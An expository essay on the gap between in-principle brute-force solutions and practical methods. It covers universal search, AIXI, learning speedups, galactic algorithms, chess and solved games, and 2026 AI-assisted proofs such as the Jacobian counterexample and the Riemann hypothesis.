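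Until recently there were very few proofs that a shortcut cannot exist. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a computer-checked proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 13 rows, each quantity is a sum of more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains. Gaussian elimination, a standard shortcut, gives the determinant without listing the products. The new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications gives the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the table's size.

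This does not settle P versus NP, but according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it led Scott Aaronson to write that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

Another result from the same week suggests how far away a proof of P ≠ NP may still be. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found the result in a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, where it was an intermediate step. The proof shows that a general circuit needs at least n(log n)^a logic gates, for some positive constant a, to tell whether a list of n items contains a duplicate. Earlier bounds for comparable tasks grew only in proportion to n. To prove P ≠ NP this way, someone would have to find a problem in NP that needs more gates than n^2, n^3 or any other fixed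 power of n.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

A proof that P ≠ NP would mean that no program can solve every case of the travelling salesman problem in polynomial time. The proof might not show which cases are hard, how often they occur, or at what size they become impractical to solve. A team could still find provably shortest tours of 80,000 bars, because nobody arranged the bars to defeat its solver. Engineers likewise solve industrial logic problems that are far too large for exhaustive search.

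In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo gave the name Heuristica to an imaginary world where NP contains problems that are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Cryptography wouldn't work there, because cryptographers need to readily produce puzzles that are hard for everyone else but whose answers they already know. So a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to protect Bitcoin. Analysts at the brokerage K33 pointed out in The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) that someone could still find a fast method for the particular puzzles Bitcoin relies on.

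Lance Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) separates the formal conjecture from the practical question of what people can compute. In June 2026 he thought that AI and other advances had already brought most of the benefits expected if P equalled NP, while codes remained unbreakable. His claim about codes became less certain on 5 December, when OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had found cryptographic weaknesses, though none that posed an immediate threat to the public.

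Theorems about growth also have little bearing on a problem of one fixed size. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so no result about how the work grows with board size can rule out a short, fast program that plays perfect chess. P = NP would not necessarily yield such a program either, because checking that a move wins requires considering every reply, then an answer to each reply, and so on, which is more than checking a single proposed solution. Beating people does not require perfect play, so programs came to play far better than any person without anyone resolving these questions.

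### One program for every problem with a test

In 1973, in the paper where he presented NP-completeness, Levin also sketched a single program that solves any problem with a verifier almost as fast as the best possible program for that problem. Ray Solomonoff later gave a detailed proof and recognised that the idea mattered for machine learning. The method, universal search, tries out programs instead of answers:

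1. Write programs as strings of bits, in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another.
2. Work in rounds. In round k, run every program of up to k bits, giving a program of l bits 2^(k − l) steps. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time.
3. Give every output to the verifier, and stop at the first one that passes.
4. If nothing passes, begin the next round, in which every program gets twice as long.

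Round k takes at most 2^k steps, because in such a code the programs' shares add up to no more than one. Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. It first gets enough time in round 20, when it is given 1,024 steps. By the end of that round, the search has used at most about two million steps. Wrong programs only waste time, since the verifier rejects their answers.

If a program A has l(A) bits and solves a problem in time T(A), universal search solves it in time at most 2^l(A) × T(A), up to a small constant factor. The multiplier depends on the length of A but not on the size of the problem. If there is a method for the travelling salesman problem whose work grows as n^2, the work of universal search also grows as n^2, with a very large multiplier, even if nobody has found that method yet.

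If P equals NP, universal search has been able to find a solution to every solvable NP problem in polynomial time since 1973. Learning that P equals NP would not make it run any faster. The Block cites Donald Knuth's long-held view that P may equal NP but that a proof might not be of much use, and universal search shows how both could be true.

The multiplier makes the method useless. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, perhaps two lines of code, but its multiplier is 2^1000, or about 10^301. Solomonoff proposed that experience can shrink this number. A searcher that has solved many problems can give short codes to the pieces that recur, so a program built from those pieces has a shorter description and the search reaches it much sooner. The table shows the effect for a 1,000-bit program that would solve the problem in one second.

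| Bits that experience supplies | Bits left to search for | Slowdown | Time to find and run the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10^301 | 3 × 10^293 years |
| 900 | 100 | 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years |
| 950 | 50 | 10^15 | 36 million years |
| 980 | 20 | 10^6 | 12 days |
| 990 | 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |

A searcher that already has 95 percent of a program can still be far from finding the rest, because each missing bit doubles the search time. A computer a thousand times faster makes up for only about ten missing bits.

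Universal search weakens the first speaker's case in the opening dispute. It is one short, known program that works for every task with a verifier, and no other program for such a task is faster by more than a constant factor. If that were enough to call search solved, theorem proving, code-breaking and circuit design would all have been solved in 1973, when universal search was published.

### AIXI and why nobody can run it

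Universal search needs a problem that stays the same however many attempts the program makes. An agent's actions change the world, and it can't undo a mistake. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the idealised learner behind Soares's indestructible box, extends the idea of universal search to agents.

At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. As with the box, it keeps the programs that fit everything it has seen and favours the simpler ones. A program of l bits gets a weight of 2^−l, so each extra bit halves its weight, just as it halves a program's share of time in universal search. For each possible action, AIXI calculates the total reward that each remaining program predicts up to some future date, assuming AIXI keeps choosing as well as it can. It then averages these totals by weight and takes the action with the highest average.

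No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, however fast it is. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and some of them run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish, so AIXI can't discard them all. Universal search avoids this problem because it needs only one program to finish with a correct answer, whatever the others do.

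Hutter also described a version that can run. It considers only programs of up to l bits and allows each of them t steps per action, so choosing an action takes about t × 2^l steps. With a limit of 1,000 bits and one second per program, the agent would need about 10^301 seconds per action. On the scale used here, acting well to earn a reward is therefore solved in principle, but the construction provides no faster way to do it.

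### How much time learning can save

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) apply universal search to language models. Like Minsky, they start from the observation that brute force with a verifier always succeeds in the end. Learning from data therefore can't improve the eventual accuracy of a searcher with unlimited time, but it can make the search faster. For example, a program could prove theorems by going through every possible proof, without any training in mathematics.

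Achille and Soatto first had to define running time for a system that works partly by chance, such as a language model writing out its reasoning. Suppose only one string of n bits opens a lock. A machine that guesses the first k bits and tries every possibility for the rest finishes 2^k times sooner than one that tries every string, but it guesses right only once in 2^k attempts, so it gains nothing. They therefore divide the length of a successful line of reasoning by its probability. A solution of 1,000 steps that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing counts as a billion steps. They show that an ordinary program can find the solution in about twice that many steps by always extending the unfinished attempt with the lowest ratio of length to probability.

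It follows that if training doubles the probability of the right line of reasoning, the search takes half as long. The central theorem states that the base-2 logarithm of the greatest speed-up training can give equals the information the training data share with the solution, measured as the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's shortest possible description. In the table above, data that supply 980 of the 1,000 bits make the search 2^980 times faster. A prompt works the same way, so a hint that supplies ten bits cuts the search time by a factor of about a thousand.

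Achille and Soatto say the theorem follows by simple algebra from their definition of time, so it is not much of a discovery about language models. But it leads to a less obvious result about which data are worth having. Past data can help with a new task only by revealing something about the process that produces both, so the number of bits saved can't exceed the length of the shortest description of that process. If a simple rule generates all the tasks, the learner soon knows the rule and then stops getting faster. Experience keeps helping only if there is an endless supply of reusable facts and methods, some common and most rare. Achille and Soatto cite evidence that human writing is like this.

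Achille and Soatto's formula also estimates how much data a learner needs. For solutions 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), it gives about 100,000 training tokens. They consider this realistic for adapting an existing model to reasoning tasks, but a clear underestimate for training one from scratch, which in practice takes trillions of tokens.

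The paper also explains that unlimited computing would make learning unnecessary. A system rewarded only for correct answers, with no penalty for time, can get a perfect score by running universal search without learning anything from its data. Achille and Soatto note that in chess, a full search of the moves eventually finds the best one, and training only shortens the wait. A system needs to learn just enough to finish within its time limit, so each doubling of the limit reduces what it has to learn by one bit. They call the extreme case a savant, which gets everything right with no insight at all. They recommend penalizing a model for the time it takes, and point out that developers of reasoning models already do something similar to save money.

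This supports Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence lies in choosing well with scarce resources. It is less convincing as a warning about present systems, because if a model still has 100 bits to find, no computer can come close to trying every possibility. The danger is greatest on tasks with few possible answers, or where the model already has most of the information it needs.

All of this depends on a verifier. Achille and Soatto assume the system can check any proposed answer, but they acknowledge that most real problems also involve uncertainty about what counts as success. For example, a person who asks for a moving eulogy can't supply a program that recognises one. They also assume the training data and the new tasks come from the same source, which is often untrue of the hardest questions people ask a model.

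For a training recipe, the largest gap is between the information in the data and what a learner can extract from it. A file of messages and their encrypted versions, all made with one 128-bit key, almost certainly determines the key. The file and the key therefore share 128 bits of information, and in the ideal case training on the file makes finding the key 2^128 times faster. But if the cipher is sound, nobody knows a practical way to extract the key from the file. Trying every key at 10^18 a second would take about eleven trillion years. The theorem covers the time saved after training but not the time training takes. It puts an upper limit on what a recipe could achieve but gives no reason to think one exists.

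### Algorithms too good for this galaxy

Two more algorithms from October 2026 are, like the new 3-SAT algorithm, faster in theory but useless in practice. One is for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n^2. The other is for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. The standard method takes time proportional to n^3. Decades of work had improved on these times only slightly, without lowering either exponent. Many theorists had come to assume that neither exponent could fall, and had used this assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

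Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers, one tall and narrow and the other short and wide, when only some entries of the product are needed. Older methods calculated either the needed entries one at a time or the whole product. The new one starts from a fast method for the whole product, which breaks the job into smaller and smaller pieces, and skips every piece that doesn't contribute to a needed entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar ideas with other multiplication methods, without success.

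The new method for 3SUM saves a factor of n^0.0008. Ignoring constant factors, it halves the work when n^0.0008 = 2, which requires a list of 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376. For shortest paths, the saving is a factor of n^0.0005, which reaches two at 2^2000 points, or about 10^602. On a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM method would save about one percent of the work. On a list with one number for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, it would save only 14 percent. These figures overstate the savings because they leave out constants that the authors describe as enormous.

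Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan coined the term "galactic algorithm" for a method that beats its rivals only on inputs too large for anyone to use. One example is the algorithm Duan and colleagues published in 2025 for finding the shortest routes from a single starting point. Its running time grows more slowly than that of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method since 1959, but *Implementation and Brief Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm* (2025) estimates that a network would need far more than 10^67 points before the version with the theoretical guarantee ran faster than Dijkstra's.

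The Kanpur method of testing for primes isn't used in practice either. According to *Galactic algorithm*, programmers prefer tests that run much faster but lack its guarantees. One such test, Miller–Rabin, usually relies on random choices and has a tiny chance of error. A version of it without random choices is always right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true.

Some theoretical improvements are useful at ordinary problem sizes. According to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*, multiplying two square matrices with 1,024 rows takes 1,073,741,824 multiplications by the school method and 282,475,249 by the method Volker Strassen found in 1969. Strassen lowered the exponent on the number of rows from 3 to about 2.81, and programmers use his method. Whether an improvement matters depends on the actual size of the problem and on the constants,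 which the theory leaves out by design. The same applies to a proof that P = NP. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Axios that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

The October results also give reason for caution about hardness claims in general. Theorists had relied on many connected proofs that a faster method for one problem would give a faster method for another. They mostly read these proofs as evidence of difficulty, since nobody could speed up any of the central problems. Once Claude had sped up one of them, the same proofs showed how to speed up many others. The main evidence that no better method existed for these problems had been that good researchers had looked for one and failed.

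### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

A theorem showing that no feasible training procedure will ever produce some ability would settle the opening dispute for that ability. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed such a result in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argued that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of computing will be enough as the situations it must handle become more complex.

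Van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who can draw examples of situations and of how people respond to them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The engineer must find a program, within a size limit, that responds as a person might slightly more often than chance would. Building on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara, they connected this task to a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, one receives examples and a guarantee that either some program under the size limit fits them perfectly or no such program does noticeably better than guessing. One has to say which is true. An engineer with a fast learning method could run it on the examples and test the program it returned. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. A fast method for human-like behaviour would therefore solve a problem that almost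 everyone believes has no fast method.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. Hirahara's problem is hard because the examples can follow any pattern, including patterns designed to be hard to find, whereas the engineer's examples come from people. To connect the two problems, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour includes patterns as hard to find as those in Hirahara's problem, but they assume this instead of proving it.

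Guerzhoy's objection looks decisive against the published proof. The mathematical part uses no fact about human beings, so one could replace "situations and responses" with "photographs and the word cat or dog" and conclude by the same steps that nobody can train a network to tell cats from dogs, even though students do this as an exercise. It is like claiming that a computer can't plan a route for eight errands because the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete. Both arguments apply a result about the worst possible input to an input that nobody has shown to be hard.

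The success of language models doesn't refute van Rooij and colleagues in the same way, because their claim is about how the difficulty grows. They regard existing systems as decoys that only look human-like. A system could do well on every conversation anyone has tried and still fail to meet their definition.

Some things are hard to learn from examples. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in the 1990s that a method able to learn every small circuit from its inputs and outputs would break widely used codes. A decryption program is small and fast, so a network could represent it, but as long as the code is secure, nobody can train a network to find it from examples. For the intractability claim to hold, some essential part of human behaviour would have to be hard to learn in the same way.

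Guerzhoy names two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would first have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove things about it. The repaired proof would also have to account for the biases of real learning systems, which favour some patterns over others before they see any data. For example, a network that looks for the same shapes everywhere in a picture learns to recognise cats from far fewer examples than a learner with no biases would need. A proof about learning from arbitrary examples can't show how much such biases would help a system learn human-like behaviour.

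## How long practical methods took in games and theorem proving

These theorems don't show how long it takes to turn a slow program into a practical one. Chess has the longest record, because people were arguing about chess machines more than a century before anyone wrote down even the slow program.

### Poe's argument and Shannon's sum

In the 1830s, Johann Maelzel toured the United States with a chess-playing automaton, a figure seated at a large cabinet, which Baron Kempelen had built in 1769. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and correctly concluded that a person was inside. In his essay, which Pollin (1997) reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)*, he also argues that no machine could play chess, an argument Yudkowsky cites.

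Poe compared the chess-playing automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He wrote that each step in arithmetic follows inevitably from the one before, so it is easy to imagine a machine carrying them out. But no chess move follows necessarily from another, he said, and the opponent's free choices would disrupt any fixed sequence. He thought this proved mathematically, without anyone looking inside the cabinet, that a mind was directing the play.

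The flaw in Poe's argument is that a machine only needs a reply to each move its opponent might make, so it doesn't have to predict which one it will be. By 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built a device that forced checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, however its opponent played. But Poe had noticed that the possibilities in chess branch at every move, which makes the game hard for a machine.

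Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed how a machine could in principle handle the branching. It considers every legal move, then every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends because the rules make it a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss and works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. Once the machine has worked back to the present position, it can pick the best move.

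Shannon then estimated how long the search would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 10^3 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10^120 variations. He wrote that a machine examining one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. That is a large understatement, since by his own figures the time is about 3 × 10^106 years. Even at 10^18 variations per second, the speed assumed earlier for the travelling salesman problem, the search would take 3 × 10^94 years.

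Shannon considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every chess position, and estimated that it would need roughly 10^43 entries. Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, estimates that people can store about 10^15 positions today.

Shannon considered perfect play impractical and merely legal play trivial, so he aimed for a machine that played about as well as a good human player. He kept the backwards calculation but stopped the search after a few moves and estimated the value of the positions reached, instead of marking them as wins, draws or losses. In his example, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The program adds up one side's pieces, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. It then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way.

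This estimate fails in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White appears to be nine points ahead for one move. Shannon therefore wanted the program to follow such sequences until the position was quiet. The program would also be slow, because looking three moves ahead for each side means 10^9 variations, which would take his imaginary machine almost 17 minutes per move.

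Poe had also argued that a real machine would win every game, whereas the automaton sometimes lost. Shannon called this a non sequitur, because Poe had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that sometimes wins. With unlimited computing, though, Poe was nearly right. The program for perfect play is short and needs no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. A program that plays passably on a real computer must also account for piece values and pawn structure and follow exchanges, and most of the work in computer chess went into additions like these.

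### Speed, pruning and learning

The first big reduction in search came from alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers, including John McCarthy, worked out in the 1950s. Suppose the program is playing White and has found a move that keeps the game level. It then finds that Black has a reply to a second move that wins White's queen. It can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies, because that one reply already makes the move worse than the first.

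Pruning never changes the answer, but how much work it saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With 30 moves in every position and three moves by each side, a full search reaches 729 million final positions. If the program always happens to try the best move first, alpha-beta reaches only 53,999 of them. In general, a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same work in the best case. For the whole game, perfect ordering would reduce 10^120 variations to roughly 10^60, which would still take 3 × 10^34 years to search at 10^18 a second.

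In May 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. It had 480 chips designed for chess and examined an average of about 126 million positions a second during the match, only 126 times as many as the machine Shannon had imagined. With good pruning, each further half-move (a move by one side) multiplies the work by about 5.5, so the extra speed let it search roughly three half-moves deeper. Ken Thompson's experiments around 1980 had suggested that each extra half-move added about 200 rating points, a large difference between players. Deep Blue also followed forcing lines much further than quiet ones, and it evaluated positions using some 8,000 features. Its designers chose the features and, with help from grandmasters, set most of their values.

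Deep Blue used special chips to beat Kasparov in 1997, but a desktop computer of the time would have been enough if anyone had known how to write the program. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that the 2020 version of the free chess program Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop from 1994. He also estimated that better algorithms had reduced the computing needed by about two orders of magnitude, equivalent to ten years of hardware progress.

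In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A search uses these numbers to decide which lines to explore. After each game, training adjusts the network's weights to move its probabilities towards the search's choices and its prediction towards the actual result. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples for the network.

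AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. In a 1,000-game match against a version of Stockfish that did not yet use machine learning, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its search was far more selective.

Learning still depended on hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, which at full speed could have done about 1.5 × 10^22 simple operations in nine hours. The fastest supercomputer of June 1997 would have needed some 440 years to do as many, so even if someone had written down AlphaZero's recipe that year, it would have been impractical to run. The two approaches later merged, and Stockfish has used a small trained network to evaluate positions since 2020.

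Progress in chess can't be divided exactly between faster hardware and better programs, because their gains multiply. A chip that is a hundred times faster helps a program much more if the program prunes well. Programs first reached the world champion's level by combining search with hand-written evaluation, on hardware far slower than today's. Learning later took them well beyond that level.

### What game researchers call solved

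Chess remains unsolved in the strict sense because nobody has proved whether White can force a win from the starting position or Black can always hold a draw. Tables of perfect play exist for every position with up to seven pieces, but the game starts with 32.

Game researchers use three grades of "solved", which Victor Allis set out in a 1994 thesis. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved the result of perfect play from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to play that way. It is weakly solved if someone also has a strategy that achieves this result from the start against any opponent. It is strongly solved if someone can find the best play from every legal position, including positions that arise only after mistakes.

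Allis counted a game as weakly or strongly solved only if the strategy could run on reasonable resources. Without that condition, Shannon's backwards search would have strongly solved chess in 1950, along with every other finite game of its type. So game researchers don't accept a program that needs unlimited computing power as a solution.

Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides, and a draw is impossible. John Nash proved in about 1949 that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't show which moves to play. Shannon proved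 a similar result in his 1950 paper for a version of chess in which a player may pass. White can force at least a draw, because if White has no winning first move, White can pass and leave Black facing the same position in mirror image.

Awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, is strongly solved. Hsu notes that researchers solved it in 2002 by storing all 889,063,398,406 positions. They worked backwards from finished games, as Shannon had described. Shannon's dictionary method is therefore practical for a game of this size.

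Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to store. Jonathan Schaeffer began working on it in 1989 and announced with colleagues in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. They built a table of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forwards from the start until every necessary line reached the table. The work took about 10^14 calculations over 18 years, with as many as 200 desktop computers running at once. That is one calculation for every five million positions. So few were enough because a weak solution needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves and can ignore positions that arise only from worse replies.

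Hiroki Takizawa used the same kind of reasoning in *Othello is Solved* (2023). Othello has about 10^28 positions, and perfect play again leads to a draw. Both proofs were computationally feasible because the projects used programs that already played well to decide which lines to examine first.

| Game | Approximate positions | A program wins against the best players | Weakly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
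| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 1994 | 2007 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 1997 | 2023 |
| Chess | 10^43 | 1997 | no |
| Go | 2 × 10^170 | 2016 | no |

In all four games, programs overtook people before anyone found a strict solution, if one has been found at all. Smaller games have been strictly solved first, as expected if the number of positions determines the computation needed. Size is a much worse guide to when programs overtook people. Chess has about 10^22 times as many positions as checkers, yet programs overtook people in the two games only three years apart (third column).

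Poker adds another complication, because players can't see each other's cards and have to bluff. In *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015), Michael Bowling and colleagues studied a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. Their program played against itself. For every decision, it kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and it then chose alternatives with larger totals more often. The average of its strategies over all the rounds approaches one that no opponent can beat. After 68 days on 4,800 processors (about 900 processor-years), the program had a strategy from which a perfect opponent could win no more than about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand.

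"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" called the game essentially solved because nobody could detect the program's remaining error in a lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With perfect play against the program, they would expect to finish some 60,000 big blinds ahead. But luck alone typically moves the total by about 39,000, so the lead would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical evidence. This definition of "solved" specifies how much error it allows, which would be useful for other capabilities too. It fits games where small errors have little effect, but not mathematical proofs, where a single wrong step can ruin the result.

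### Listing every proof

A program that goes through every possible proof, as Gödel's machine could, will eventually prove any statement that has a proof. In 1957, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw estimated how long such a program would take. They called it the British Museum algorithm, because it seemed to them about as sensible as putting monkeys at typewriters to reproduce all the books in the British Museum. It starts from the axioms and applies every permitted step to everything it has proved so far. They tested it on the sixty or so theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise that derives mathematics from logic. Only six of the first thousand theorems it would generate were in the chapter. They guessed that it might have to generate a hundred million theorems to include the rest, which would take hundreds of thousands of years on their computer.

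Their own program, the Logic Theorist, worked backwards from the theorem, looking for earlier results of a similar form that would imply it. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it, about half of those 38 in under a minute each.

In 1958 Hao Wang did far better with a systematic method. His program proved more than 200 theorems from the first five chapters in less than three minutes, not counting the time spent reading and printing. These theorems are about how statements combine with "and", "or" and "not". Each contains only a few letters that stand for statements, and even four letters have just 16 combinations of true and false. A program can confirm such a theorem in a moment by trying every combination, whereas an exhaustive search over proofs would have taken longer than recorded history. The amount of computation brute force needs therefore depends on what the program lists, and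 finding the right thing to list can be most of the solution.

Wang's shortcut doesn't extend to most of mathematics, where a statement usually covers infinitely many cases. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, after eight days of computing. Some mathematicians would count that as the important new theorem, but computers proved few others of comparable interest in the following decades.

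Progress was steadier on SAT problems, the family that includes 3-SAT and the puzzles Wang's program handled. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers. They found that algorithms had contributed at least as much to this progress as hardware.

In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Thorsten Koch and colleagues made a similar comparison for integer programming, which looks for the best answer when some quantities must be whole numbers. The travelling salesman problem is a special case. Over two decades, computers became about 20 times faster at this work and algorithms about 50 times faster, for a total speedup of about 1,000 times. If each doubling counts equally, algorithms supplied 57 percent of the gain.

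They warned that this underestimates the improvement in algorithms, because the average leaves out many problems that new solvers finish in seconds but old ones can't solve in any reasonable time. The speedup also varies a lot between problems. Still, someone who stopped working on algorithms in 2001 and waited for faster machines would have gained only the factor of 20 from hardware, without the further factor of 50 from better algorithms.

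### A counterexample nobody would have found by trial

In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open questions in mathematics. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. The conjecture was that if the formulas are reversible near every point, so that slightly different inputs always give different outputs, then they are reversible everywhere, with no two inputs giving the same output.

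On 20 July 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced three formulas in three variables, found with the company's model Claude Fable, that disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Anyone can check them by hand. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the formulas cannot be reversed overall. A short calculation shows that their Jacobian determinant equals −2 everywhere, and because it is never zero, they are reversible near every point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) completed a computer check the same day, described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

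Terence Tao's post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, explains why the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The determinant could contain 1,329 nonconstant terms (Tao wrote 1,299, an arithmetic error), all of which must cancel. A typical formula of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

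The three formulas have 360 coefficients in all, and in the published example each is a whole number between −12 and 12. A blind search through every combination in that range would take about 10^503 attempts. Each attempt would be easy to test, so the search was solved in principle as soon as anyone could state the test. That solution had no practical use, and before July people didn't even know that there was anything to find.

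Tao also found a reason the example exists. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any one of them can serve as the linear expression while the other two make up the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same product. After a slight change to a pair, though, it is still clear which factor was the linear one, because its root stays apart from the other two. The multiplication can therefore be reversed near every point, but not over the whole space at once. The remaining step is to reduce the setting to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfying explanation of why this is possible.

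Someone who thought to start from multiplication could have skipped nearly all of the 10^503 candidates, just as Newell and Simon's colouring argument avoids the need to check any arrangement of dominoes. It isn't known whether Claude took this route. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* noted that nobody had published how Alpöge and his colleagues prompted the model.

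### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous case came four months later and involved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function (the inputs where it equals zero) lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to any size stays close to a known formula.

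According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, many experts spent little time on the Riemann hypothesis because nobody had a path to a proof. In August 2026 Claude raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, but Anthropic said it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. The hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

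On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. His account, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, runs from 6 October, with a result that OpenAI had announced, to 16 November, with a more general form of the hypothesis. The proof develops Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the problem. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then went far ahead of him. If 6 October is the right starting point, the proof took 41 days from the first usable idea.

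Anthropic may still have been right in August about its techniques, since the November proof used a different approach. But it would have been wrong to conclude that a proof was a long way off because those techniques wouldn't produce one. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

The proof came as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and people needed about a day to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests. The statement in the code had to be the real Riemann hypothesis, the code had to compile, the theorem it proved had to match that statement exactly, and separate checking programs had to accept every step. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)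 reports further checks on all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

Five days later, Anthropic researchers used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). If each line has 40 characters, drawn from 100 possible symbols, the number of possible texts of that length has about six million digits. A program that listed them all would eventually have reached this proof, just as the British Museum algorithm would have reached all of *Principia*.

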